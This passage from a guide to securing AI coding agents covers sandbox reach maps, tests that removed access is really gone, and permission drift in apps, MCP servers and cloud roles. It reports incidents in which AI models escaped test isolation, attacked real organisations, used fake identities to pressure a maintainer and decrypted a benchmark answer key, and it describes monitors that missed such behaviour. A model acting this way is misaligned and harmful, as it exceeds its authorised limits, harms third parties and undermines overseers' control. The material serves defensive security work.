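OpenAI still allows some connections because it has to run and monitor its experiments. After the July incident, it kept those for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI had its own models attack the environment, they found flaws in almost all of these services, each giving a limited form of internet access. OpenAI has since patched the flaws and tightened the restrictions. In a statement reproduced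 in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it adds that the attacking models found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

Physical disconnection would remove the exceptions, but research teams would have to work at data centres around the world. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, pointed this out and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost.

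### Ordinary misdesign or a changed threat?

Many security specialists found the incident unremarkable. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a classic failure of isolation, because OpenAI separated the agents but gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the package service was unnecessary because the agents could have requested packages from a person or another agent and received them in a read-only location. The Stack also found that an OpenAI engineer had given a talk on 1 July about using minimal virtual machines to make escape harder. OpenAI had evidently thought carefully about containing the agents, but they reached the internet through a service it had deliberately connected.

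Researchers who studied the Hugging Face side also describe old techniques and a very noisy attack in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. The agents took 17,600 actions in four and a half days, most of which failed.

OpenAI argues that the models' abilities changed the threat. It had balanced security against usefulness in its controls based on the danger as it understood it then, and some workloads did need packages. It now advises organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Agents can work for days, share what they find, and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

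Bad design better explains why the path existed. The long-established principle of least privilege already counted against giving every agent a shared service that had an internet connection and let agents leave messages. OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time doesn't excuse the July tests either, because its staff had seen agents misuse the service in May and June.

The misdesign argument is weaker on what design would have been good enough. OpenAI responded to the early July compromise conventionally, by rebuilding the service and blocking the known routes, and the agents found a new way through within two days. Many companies run a similar package service and rely on regular patching, which is reasonable if new flaws turn up slowly but much less so if the programs inside the sandbox can find the flaws themselves. The results from the metrics, logging and authentication services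 suggest that Artifactory was not unusually weak. The models' abilities therefore make an old design error more dangerous and make some connections unsafe that a careful designer might once have accepted.

### Drawing a reach map

A reach map shows everything an agent could get to through the services it is allowed to use. The calculation starts with the sandbox and repeats one step:

`R₁ = every service the sandbox can connect to`

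`Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus everything that a service in Rₙ can connect to`

The process ends when a step adds nothing new. In OpenAI's test environment, R₁ contained the package service and R₂ already contained the internet. The arrows must show where a service could connect, even if it is supposed to connect there for only one purpose. OpenAI knew its package service could reach the internet but relied on the service to use that connection only for packages.

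Like the safe upper bound that Miller and Shapiro described for authority, the map overstates what an agent can really do. Most maps soon include the whole internet, so the useful information is how many steps away something is and what would stop the agent at each one. To draw the map for the bug fix, the developer could:

1. List every address the sandbox can connect to, including the name server.
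2. Write down everything the agent can do at each address, with its own credential, with somebody else's, and with none.
3. List where each service can connect, and which credentials it uses there.
4. Note who else reads or runs what the agent leaves behind.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new service, and look for the earliest place to cut each path.

Suppose the sandbox can reach three services. The details below are illustrative.

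| Allowed service | What the agent can do there | What lies behind it | Where to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's package service | Download packages, and perhaps store files | The public registries and the rest of the internet, plus every colleague who installs from the same service | Copy the needed packages into a read-only folder and drop the connection |
| The code-hosting service | Push a branch and open a pull request, or upload to another account if the agent finds a key for one | The project's test machine, which runs the new code with its own secrets and internet connection | Accept only the session's own token, and test unreviewed code without secrets or a network |
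| The name server | Look up any name | Outside servers that receive the question | Answer only for approved names |

The first row would have looked harmless on an allowlist, where it is a single internal address. The second has the same weakness as Claude Cowork's list, and the same remedy. It also has a path that no firewall around the sandbox can close, because the test machine is outside the sandbox and runs whenever the agent pushes a change.

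With all three cuts in place, the agent can still send data out in the pull request itself. Only colleagues would see that data in a private repository. If the repository is public, anyone can read it, so the developer should leave nothing in the sandbox that would harm the company if published.

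## Testing that removed access is really gone

A connection marked as cut in a reach map may still work, and trying it is the way to check. A developer can write "no network" in a settings file that the sandbox never reads, or delete the publishing token from the agent's settings while the package registry still accepts the token.

Let *D* be the set of destinations that the owner has decided to allow, and *E* the set that a program in the sandbox can really connect to. The restriction holds if:

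`E ⊆ D`

A policy document records *D*, and a sentence in the agent's prompt may change what the agent believes about *E*. Neither changes *E*, which depends on how the network and its services are configured. The same goes for files and credentials.

### Four incidents behind a restriction that did not hold

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

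Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

The review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

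| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered the systems of a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a production database | No run stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | The registry removed the package after about an hour |
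| Internal research model | 1 | Entered an unrelated company's application | The model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The agents could reach the public internet, and in the Opus 4.7 runs the agent's own container had a direct connection. Anthropic describes the general fault as a misconfiguration of the machines Claude accessed during the exercises, so a check from the starting container alone might have missed some open paths.

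Other developers used the same evaluator. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. Meta's case involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model and one undisclosed service, according to The Next Web (2026). Willison (2026) noted that Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in a May test.

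Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, which Irregular has since disabled, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. Disabling one scenario is enough if it alone was at fault, but if several scenarios shared a faulty network setting, each of them needs to be retested.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

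In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as intended. The models had been working from a false statement about their environment, and they kept calling the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned too. It named two problems: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It also admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

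The new explanation is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models at chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that read the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

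Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was considerably less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism in July, but that decision may have been luck, since the model continued in most of the reruns.

Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that seems right. But the September account shows that a capable model that finds a gap can't be relied on to recognize it as a mistake and leave it alone. The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as fake.

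### The UK case, in which access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar-looking incident in the same month, but with a different cause. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. In the notation above, *E* matched *D*, so a test of the configuration would have passed.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents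 already had the access they needed to take these actions, and none tried to break out of the sandbox.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July through general monitoring, since the test had no monitoring of its own, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

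Warning the model more clearly might not have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other developers. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI also edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

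AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

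### Checks before and during a run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They were written for cybersecurity tests, but most of them suit any agent that runs unattended:

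1. Verify the configuration before every run. By default, the sandbox should be able to connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside it. The check should start from every machine the agent might come to control. It should also cover the way out. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and then tried eight times to give up, Infosecurity Magazine reported, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going.
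2. Have the sandbox probed under supervision. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration first and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person watches closely, the internet is disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.
3. Confirm that the task can be solved. An agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish, as the unsolvable tasks in OpenAI's test showed. This only reduces the risk. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.
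4. State limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If the configuration fails, the second sentence becomes false and may persuade the agent that whatever it reaches is simulated, while the first still applies. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions, which none of the prompts in the four incidents did.
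5. Stop any run that leaves its scope. A monitor that knows the scope follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three July incidents and got different results. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. A monitor that checked the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Cybersecurity tests are unusually hard to monitor because, as Irregular points out, most existing tools flag the attacks a model is supposed to carry out, so an alarm is of little use unless the monitor can tell permitted targets from others.

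For the bug-fixing agent, verifying the configuration could come down to a short script. These tests are illustrative:

| Access removed | Test | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The open internet | Connect from the sandbox to an outside server the developer controls | The connection fails and the server records nothing |
| Unapproved name lookups | Look up a made-up name in a domain the developer controls | The question never arrives at that domain's name server |
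| The developer's own files | Open a harmless marker file in the home folder | The sandbox contains no such file |
| Other repositories | Use the session's token to read a second private project | The code-hosting service refuses |
| The publishing token | Present the old token to the registry from an ordinary machine | The registry rejects it |

The last test has to run outside the sandbox, because inside it the closed network would block the attempt even if the token still worked. A connection can also fail because the test is broken, so the developer should also run the first two tests from an ordinary machine, where they ought to succeed.

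Keeping the test results also helps. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy AI tests, suggests that an evaluator should be able to trace, even months later, which runs used a faulty configuration. With a reliable record of each run's network access, Anthropic could have identified the affected runs directly instead of searching millions of transcripts for signs of that access.

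### Why one test is not enough

A sandbox that passes a test may fail it days later, even if nobody has changed the sandbox itself. According to OpenAI, accidental gaps can appear in fast-changing systems when people make mistakes, change something without realizing that it matters for security, or make several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

Suppose the developer has kept the sandbox's connection to the company's package service, but only for downloads. One colleague then lets the sandbox save test reports there. A week later, another colleague who doesn't know about the sandbox sets the service to copy its files to a public mirror for customers. Anything the agent saves there is now public, though a test run right after the first change would have found no path to the internet. Each change is sensible on its own, so a reviewer who looks at them separately could easily approve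 both. The test therefore has to cover the whole path and run again after either change. Updates to the agent's tools can also introduce such changes.

Some changes happen outside the company. Irregular had checked that its fictional company name did not belong to a real one, but missed an obscure website that used it. Even a thorough check could have gone out of date, because anyone can register a new domain the next day. Irregular now argues for rechecking names and environments before each run.

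OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to try to break its security invariants at regular intervals. These invariants are properties that must stay true through every change, such as "no program in this sandbox can reach the internet". The tests cover software components, supporting services and configuration together. The first assessments used OpenAI's existing security teams and processes, but it plans to move towards continuous testing with less human direction. Automated probes also check that the controls still work, and tripwires raise an alarm if something touches them.

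By November this kind of testing was partly in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Such testing is itself risky because it involves asking a capable model to break out. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes voluntary practices that the three US agencies published in October. These would use AI for such testing only where actions outside the scope could not harm critical systems. The agencies also want operators to check monitors, logs, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents after an incident.

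Most developers can't afford to run a team of attacking models, but a script like the one for the bug fix takes seconds and can run before every session. They can save the supervised probing for when the model, the network or a connected service changes.

### What a passed test cannot show

A failed test proves that a path exists, but a pass shows only that the tester did not get through by the routes it tried on that day. A pass can't rule out an undiscovered flaw, and a stronger model may find one that a weaker model missed. It also doesn't show whether *D* was a sensible choice, which was the problem AISI had.

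Watching how agents behave is a particularly weak way to find an open path. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no incident in *n* runs would be:

`(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ`

At a rate of about one incident per 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs, so a clean result would give almost no reassurance. It would take about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A direct attempt to connect from the right machine could have exposed the same fault at once.

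Good behaviour in a simulation is also hard to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulated test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for a real network. Even a 30% rate is far too high for an owner to leave a gap open and rely on the model not to use it.

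## How updates change what an approved tool can do

A developer approves an agent's access as it stands on one day. Updates to the tools, operating system, cloud services and model then arrive, often without anyone reconsidering the approval. Drift is any change over time in what an installed tool offers or does, and much of it is harmless, such as a bug fix or a reworded help text. The dangerous kind is widening, in which an update lets an approved tool do something it could not do before.

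An agent's authority depends on at least four things:

`authority = f(permissions, tools, platform, model)`

An approval usually records only the permissions, and all four can change. The table gives an illustrative case of each for the bug-fixing agent.

| What changes | How the agent's authority could grow |
|---|---|
| Permissions | An update to the code-hosting connector requests access to more repositories |
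| Tools | The code-hosting server adds a tool that deletes branches |
| Platform | The company switches on a new service, and an old key in the sandbox also opens it |
| Model | The coding product moves to a model that can exploit a flaw in the sandbox |

### Software that asks for more

The longest records of how updates change permissions come from phone apps. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016) compared seven snapshots of the store from October 2014 to June 2016. It counted only the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, which guard private data such as contacts and location. In an average quarter, 13.2% of updated apps added at least one such permission, and 7.9% removed at least one.

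A typical app gained permissions slowly. Apps with more than a million downloads averaged 5.1 dangerous permissions at the start of the 20 months and 5.5 at the end. Across the whole store, though, about 25,000 apps added permissions every three months. In a random sample, 18% of the most popular apps had added permissions, compared with 5% of the others. Popular apps probably get more updates, which could explain some of that gap.

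Android has since replaced the single list of permissions at installation with prompts that appear while the app is running. However, Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others from the same group, which Android grants without a new prompt. For example, if an app already has permission to read text messages so that it can pick up login codes, an update could add permission to send messages.

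In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) found that of 2,244,575 apps for which they had more than one version, 381,026 (17%) had added a permission in a group that an earlier version already used. They also built pairs of test apps for all nine groups of dangerous permissions and updated them on phones with Android 16. The phones granted the new permission every time, with no prompt or notification, and the settings screen did not distinguish it from the old one.

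The 17% figure is based on what apps declared, so it includes apps whose users had refused the whole group and therefore granted nothing. For 22.77% of the apps that expanded, the two versions came from different app stores, and some of those differences may be regional variants that no user received as an update. The practice has also become rarer, with the yearly count falling from a peak of about 22,000 apps around 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 from 2022 to 2024. Those yearly counts are too low to add up to 381,026, so they presumably cover only some of the apps, but the decline is steep. Apps do still add permissions silently. On one phone with 214 apps, Akanji and colleagues recorded 23 silent additions by 13 apps in 96 days, and some of those apps had more than a billion installations.

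Android grouped permissions to spare users constant prompts, and agent products have the same reason to group them. A coding product would repeat Android's design if it treated approval of a tool server as approval of every tool the server ever offers.

### Tool servers that change what they offer

An MCP server can gain tools without requesting any new permission from the operating system, since it already runs with whatever access it has. The official MCP registry is a public directory in which anyone can publish a server under a name. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied all of it in August 2026, a total of 21,643 servers. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and their histories show how the entries changed:

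- 51.1% changed their description, the software packages they install or the network addresses they use.
- 40.6% made at least one silent change, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same but its description or destination did not.
- 4.2% (370 servers) moved a remote address to a different host while keeping their name in the registry.

The word "silent" makes the 40.6% sound worse than it is, because most of these servers had rewritten their description, which could mean correcting a typo. The moves to another host matter more. A client that connects to the new address sends its requests, and possibly its credentials, to a different machine, and MCP has no mechanism for telling the user. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine migrations.

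Servers with silent changes also had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding in an automated scan of their code. This doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses. Kraishan attributes both to careless development, which is plausible. Project size may also contribute, since larger projects gave the scanner more code to flag and the comparison did not adjust for size. Only 56% of the scanner findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real.

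A larger gap in the census is that none of the registry's 72,606 version records lists the tools a server offers or the inputs they take. A server could add a tool that deletes files, and its registry entry would look the same.

#### Changes in the tools themselves

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers and compared each server's first tools with its latest ones. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged. The average server also gained tools, and its tools took more inputs. Many of the modifications changed only a description, and the 32.5% figure doesn't separate out those that gave a tool new powers.

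Even a new description of a tool can change what an agent does, because the model chooses its actions partly from that text. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched for all trains between the two cities. After an update, the description of one input pointed the agent to a separate tool for looking up station codes. The agent then searched only between one station in each city, so its list of trains was incomplete. A similar misreading could do much more harm with a tool that deletes files.

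#### How fast entries go out of date

A security review of a server's description applies only while the description stays the same. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked the official registry for 89 days as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description.

On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each change had hit a random server, the share that had changed after 30 days would have been:

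`1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%`

The measured share was only a third of that because the same servers kept changing. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes, while 75.2% of servers never changed. New servers were the least stable. Among servers that Bharti could follow for at least ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

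Kraishan's 51.1% is much higher than these figures, but it excludes every server with only one version. About 21% of all servers in the registry changed in Kraishan's census, close to the quarter that changed over Bharti's 89 days. The comparison is rough because the two studies define a change somewhat differently.

Bharti's data also suggest that servers gain tools more often than they lose them. Some servers state in their description how many tools they have. Developers raised this number 248 times and lowered it 17 times, and one server's count went from 8 to 27 in a day. These counts are the developers' own claims. Bharti did not observe the live tool lists, so an unchanged entry doesn't establish that the server itself is unchanged.

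### Platforms that change beneath a fixed permission

An agent's access can also grow when its tools and permissions stay exactly as they were. The clearest documented case concerns Google's API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to Google's services. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how it happened:

1. A developer created a key for Google Maps and put it in the code of a public web page, as Google's documentation instructed. The key identified the project for billing and opened nothing private.
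2. Later, somebody switched on the interface to Google's Gemini models for the same project.
3. The old key now worked for Gemini too. Anyone who copied it from the web page could read files that the project had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on its account.

Nobody had edited the key, and Google sent no warning. By default, a key was valid for every service enabled in its project, so enabling a new service also gave the key access to it. Leon searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. One was on the website of a Google product and had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed.

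Google first classified the behaviour as intended. In December 2025 it reclassified the report as a bug and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini, and in January 2026 it labelled the flaw a privilege escalation. It was still working on the underlying cause in early February. An inventory of the kind described earlier would have listed such a key as harmless, and that listing would have been correct until somebody enabled Gemini.

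#### Cloud roles that the provider maintains

Cloud providers offer ready-made lists of permissions that customers can attach to a person, a program or an agent. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, calls these managed policies. Customers cannot edit them, and when AWS updates one, the change applies wherever the policy is attached. AWS warns that these policies may grant more permissions than a customer needs, and recommends writing a narrower policy instead.

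Some of these updates add real powers. In August 2025, AWS updated a policy for SageMaker Unified Studio, its product for data and machine-learning work, to allow the creation of service-linked roles, which let AWS services act within a customer's account. A much larger policy covers the automated systems used by AWS's support staff. The AWS documentation for China lists 145 permissions added to that policy in December 2025 and another 105 in January 2026.

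The provider can also add a permission by mistake. For about eight and a half hours in December 2021, the support policy included permission to read the contents of customers' stored files. AWS (2021) called the addition inadvertent and reversed it. According to AWS, nobody could have used the permission, because the support systems had no function for opening such files. An agent with a shell would not have that protection, because if its role gains permission to read files, it can usually run the command that reads them.

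#### New features in the operating system

A sandbox that relies on rules in the operating system's kernel covers the features its designers knew about, but it may not cover features the kernel gains later, as Linux's recent history shows.

The Linux kernel's io_uring feature lets a program submit a queue of operations at once. A seccomp filter, which blocks chosen system calls, can block the queue as a whole but can't inspect the operations in it. The developers of Lix, a package manager that builds software in a sandbox, made io_uring unavailable there, partly because the kernel's developers routinely add new operations to it. If the filter had kept allowing io_uring, each addition could have given sandboxed programs a new capability.

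Filters that list what is allowed avoid this kind of widening. Docker, a widely used system for running containers, uses such an allowlist by default, so it blocks any system call that its developers have not approved. This can also break harmless programs. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that containers began crashing after Linux 6.11 introduced a call named uretprobe, which was not on Docker's list. Somebody soon noticed the omission, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected.

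Tools that check a sandbox can also become outdated. In *Am I still contained*, the blogger raesene (2025) ran a program that reports which system calls a container blocks. It listed 54 but omitted io_uring, which Docker's default filter also blocks. Understating the restrictions is the safer error, but an owner who relies on such a report could still get a wrong picture of what a newer kernel allows.

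Landlock, another Linux sandboxing mechanism, restricts only the kinds of action that a program names when it sets up the sandbox. The documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), explains that this keeps a system update from making the sandbox stricter, which could break applications. It also means that restrictions introduced later do nothing until somebody adds them to the program.

Landlock, for example, has been able to restrict TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, since version 4, but it could not restrict UDP, which most name lookups use, until version 10. A sandbox written for version 4 to block all TCP connections would still leave UDP open on a computer with version 10, unless another control blocked it. Running the sandbox on an older version is also risky. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and skip the rest. If the sandbox did this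 on a computer with version 3, it would start without any network restrictions, and the developer might not notice.

### A more capable model with the same permissions

Replacing an agent's model with a newer one can increase the harm the agent can do, even if its permissions stay the same. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that one recognized the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. A weaker model with the same access might not have managed either. In April 2026, Anthropic also decided that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too large for a general release, though it expected to release models of similar ability more broadly once defences had improved.

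AISI's decision to accept open internet access became outdated this way, and OpenAI's shared package service became more dangerous once models could find new flaws in it.

A new model may call for a new review, depending on how the owner did the old one. If the owner rated each permission by the worst that any program could do with it, the rating still holds. In practice, people tend to leave out harms that seem too difficult to bring about. The developer in the running example may have accepted a container because escaping it would require finding an unknown kernel flaw. That judgement depends on the model's skill, so it needs to be reviewed when the model changes.

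A new model can also behave better, as two did in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, so a replacement could raise or lower the expected damage. Models differed widely in their restraint on ToolPrivBench, so an owner who switches to a cheaper model could lose most of the restraint that the original approval relied on.

### Local and remote tools

Owners have far more control over a tool that runs on their own machine than over a remote one. Anyone with the skill can read a local tool's code, and pinning can hold it to one reviewed version so that any change needs a new approval. The operator of a remote tool can change its code at any time, without sending the owner an update to inspect or refuse. Anthropic points out that the decision made at installation may then no longer apply. It continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory, and advises users to treat any others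 as untrusted and try them on fake data first. Such a trial is worthwhile, but it shows only how the tool behaved at the time.

Remote tools can also stop working. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute most of the failures to faulty deployments as the servers changed. An agent whose usual tool has stopped working may switch to a more powerful one, as many models did on ToolPrivBench.

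Pinning a local tool does not prevent every change in how it behaves. Most tools depend on other packages, and if the tool's settings accept any recent version of a package, reinstalling the same version of the tool can bring in different code. Kraishan's scanner flagged 425 of 14,353 servers for dependencies that were not fixed or verified, and this was its most reliable category, with 39 of 42 checked findings correct. A pinned tool may also just pass requests to an online service, which can change while the code on the user's machine stays the same. Pinning has no effect on the kernel, the cloud provider's policies or the model. It also delays security fixes, so someone has to keep reviewing new versions.

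A local tool isn't necessarily safer than a remote one, because it may have direct access to the developer's files, while a remote tool normally receives only what the agent sends it. For the bug fix, the code formatter would be better as a pinned local program inside the sandbox. The code-hosting service has to be remote, so the developer depends on the session token's limits.

### Careless growth and deliberate betrayal

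Most widening of permissions appears to be careless. In the Google Play snapshots, the permission that apps most often added, and also most often removed, was the one to change the user's calendar. In 7,574 cases, an app added this permission and then removed it within the study period. Taylor and Martinovic take this as a sign that developers were unsure what their apps needed.

The newer Android study supports the same conclusion. Of the apps that silently gained permissions, 98.37% were not flagged as malware, meaning that fewer than 20 antivirus programs had identified them as malicious. The odds of gaining permissions were 1.35 times as high for flagged apps, but most of that difference vanished when Akanji and colleagues compared apps with similar numbers of permissions. Among apps with at least 24 permissions, however, the odds were about twice as high for flagged apps. Malicious apps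 that antivirus programs missed count as harmless in these figures, so the true share of malicious apps may be higher.

In a betrayal, the owner of a tool, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, deliberately waits until people rely on the tool before adding something harmful. Security researchers call this a rug pull and have demonstrated it with MCP servers in laboratories, but how often it happens in practice is unknown. Kraishan found no server with openly hostile instructions in its tool descriptions, but the scan would have missed disguised ones. The registry also doesn't show which of the 370 servers that moved host had changed owners.

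A takeover could also happen when a name disappears from the registry and later returns. Bharti counted 778 such returns, only 12 of them with a different description. Names are also tied to a GitHub account or a web domain, so a stranger would first have to gain control of one of those. This kind of takeover therefore looks unlikely, but the data can't rule it out because they don't include ownership.

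A careless developer has no reason to hide a new tool, so comparing two versions will often reveal it. Waiting a few weeks before adopting a new server would also avoid the period in which entries change most. Neither precaution works well against someone who has planned the change. A hostile remote server can keep returning the same list of tools while it copies every file it receives, and its operator may deliberately wait a long time before doing anything harmful.

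Limiting a tool's access helps in both cases. If the code formatter runs on a copy of one repository with no network connection, a hostile update could damage the copy or insert bad code into the patch, where a reviewer might catch it, but it could not send the repository's code to anyone.

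## Deciding when an update needs a new approval

No developer can review every update from scratch, so a coding product needs a rule for when an earlier approval still holds. If it asks for approval after every change, most prompts will concern harmless changes, and people who see many prompts soon stop reading them. Asking only when an update would break calls that used to work reduces the number of prompts, but it can miss updates that add new powers, since these seldom break anything.

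### How browsers and phones ask again

Browsers have faced this choice for years with extensions, the add-on programs that users install. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome disables an extension when an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, and re-enables it only if the user accepts. Firefox asks before it installs such an update, and if the user refuses, the previous version keeps working, as Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* explains. This makes refusing easier, but the user misses any security fixes in the new version.

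Chrome is designed to ask for a new approval only when an update gives an extension meaningfully more power. According to the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser compares the warnings that the old and new permissions would produce. An extension that can already access every google.com site may add maps.google.com without a prompt, because the old warning covers it. Permissions that Chrome considers relatively harmless, such as storing the extension's own data, have no warning and never trigger a prompt. Chrome also compares the update with every permission the user has granted and not revoked, including any the extension has since dropped, so an extension can drop a permission and later take it back without asking.

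Android asks for approval less often because of its permission groups. Google's *Permissions on Android* warns developers that a permission can move to another group without notice. Akanji and colleagues built an app that notifies the user of each silent addition, and used it to count the additions on their phone. It showed about one notice every four days, which seems bearable.

Asking users to approve an extension again can drive some of them away. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that needed to open two pop-up windows at once. The only suitable permission also covered websites' access to the camera, microphone and location. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve all of this, and 50,000 of them left within days, compared with about 700 on a normal day. Maddock suspects that most had not used the extension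 for some time. The loss led to a better design, in which the extension requests the permission only when the feature needs it.

Browsers can compare permissions because they have a fixed list of them and enforce it. MCP has no such list for tools, so a client can compare only a tool's definition. The definition consists mainly of a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and the values each may have.

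### Pinning and signed definitions

The simplest check is to pin the tool's definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the definition. Any change to the definition gives a different hash, and finding another definition with the same hash is practically impossible. The client stores the hash when the user approves the tool and recomputes it each time the server lists its tools. If the hashes differ, the client blocks the tool and asks the user to approve it again.

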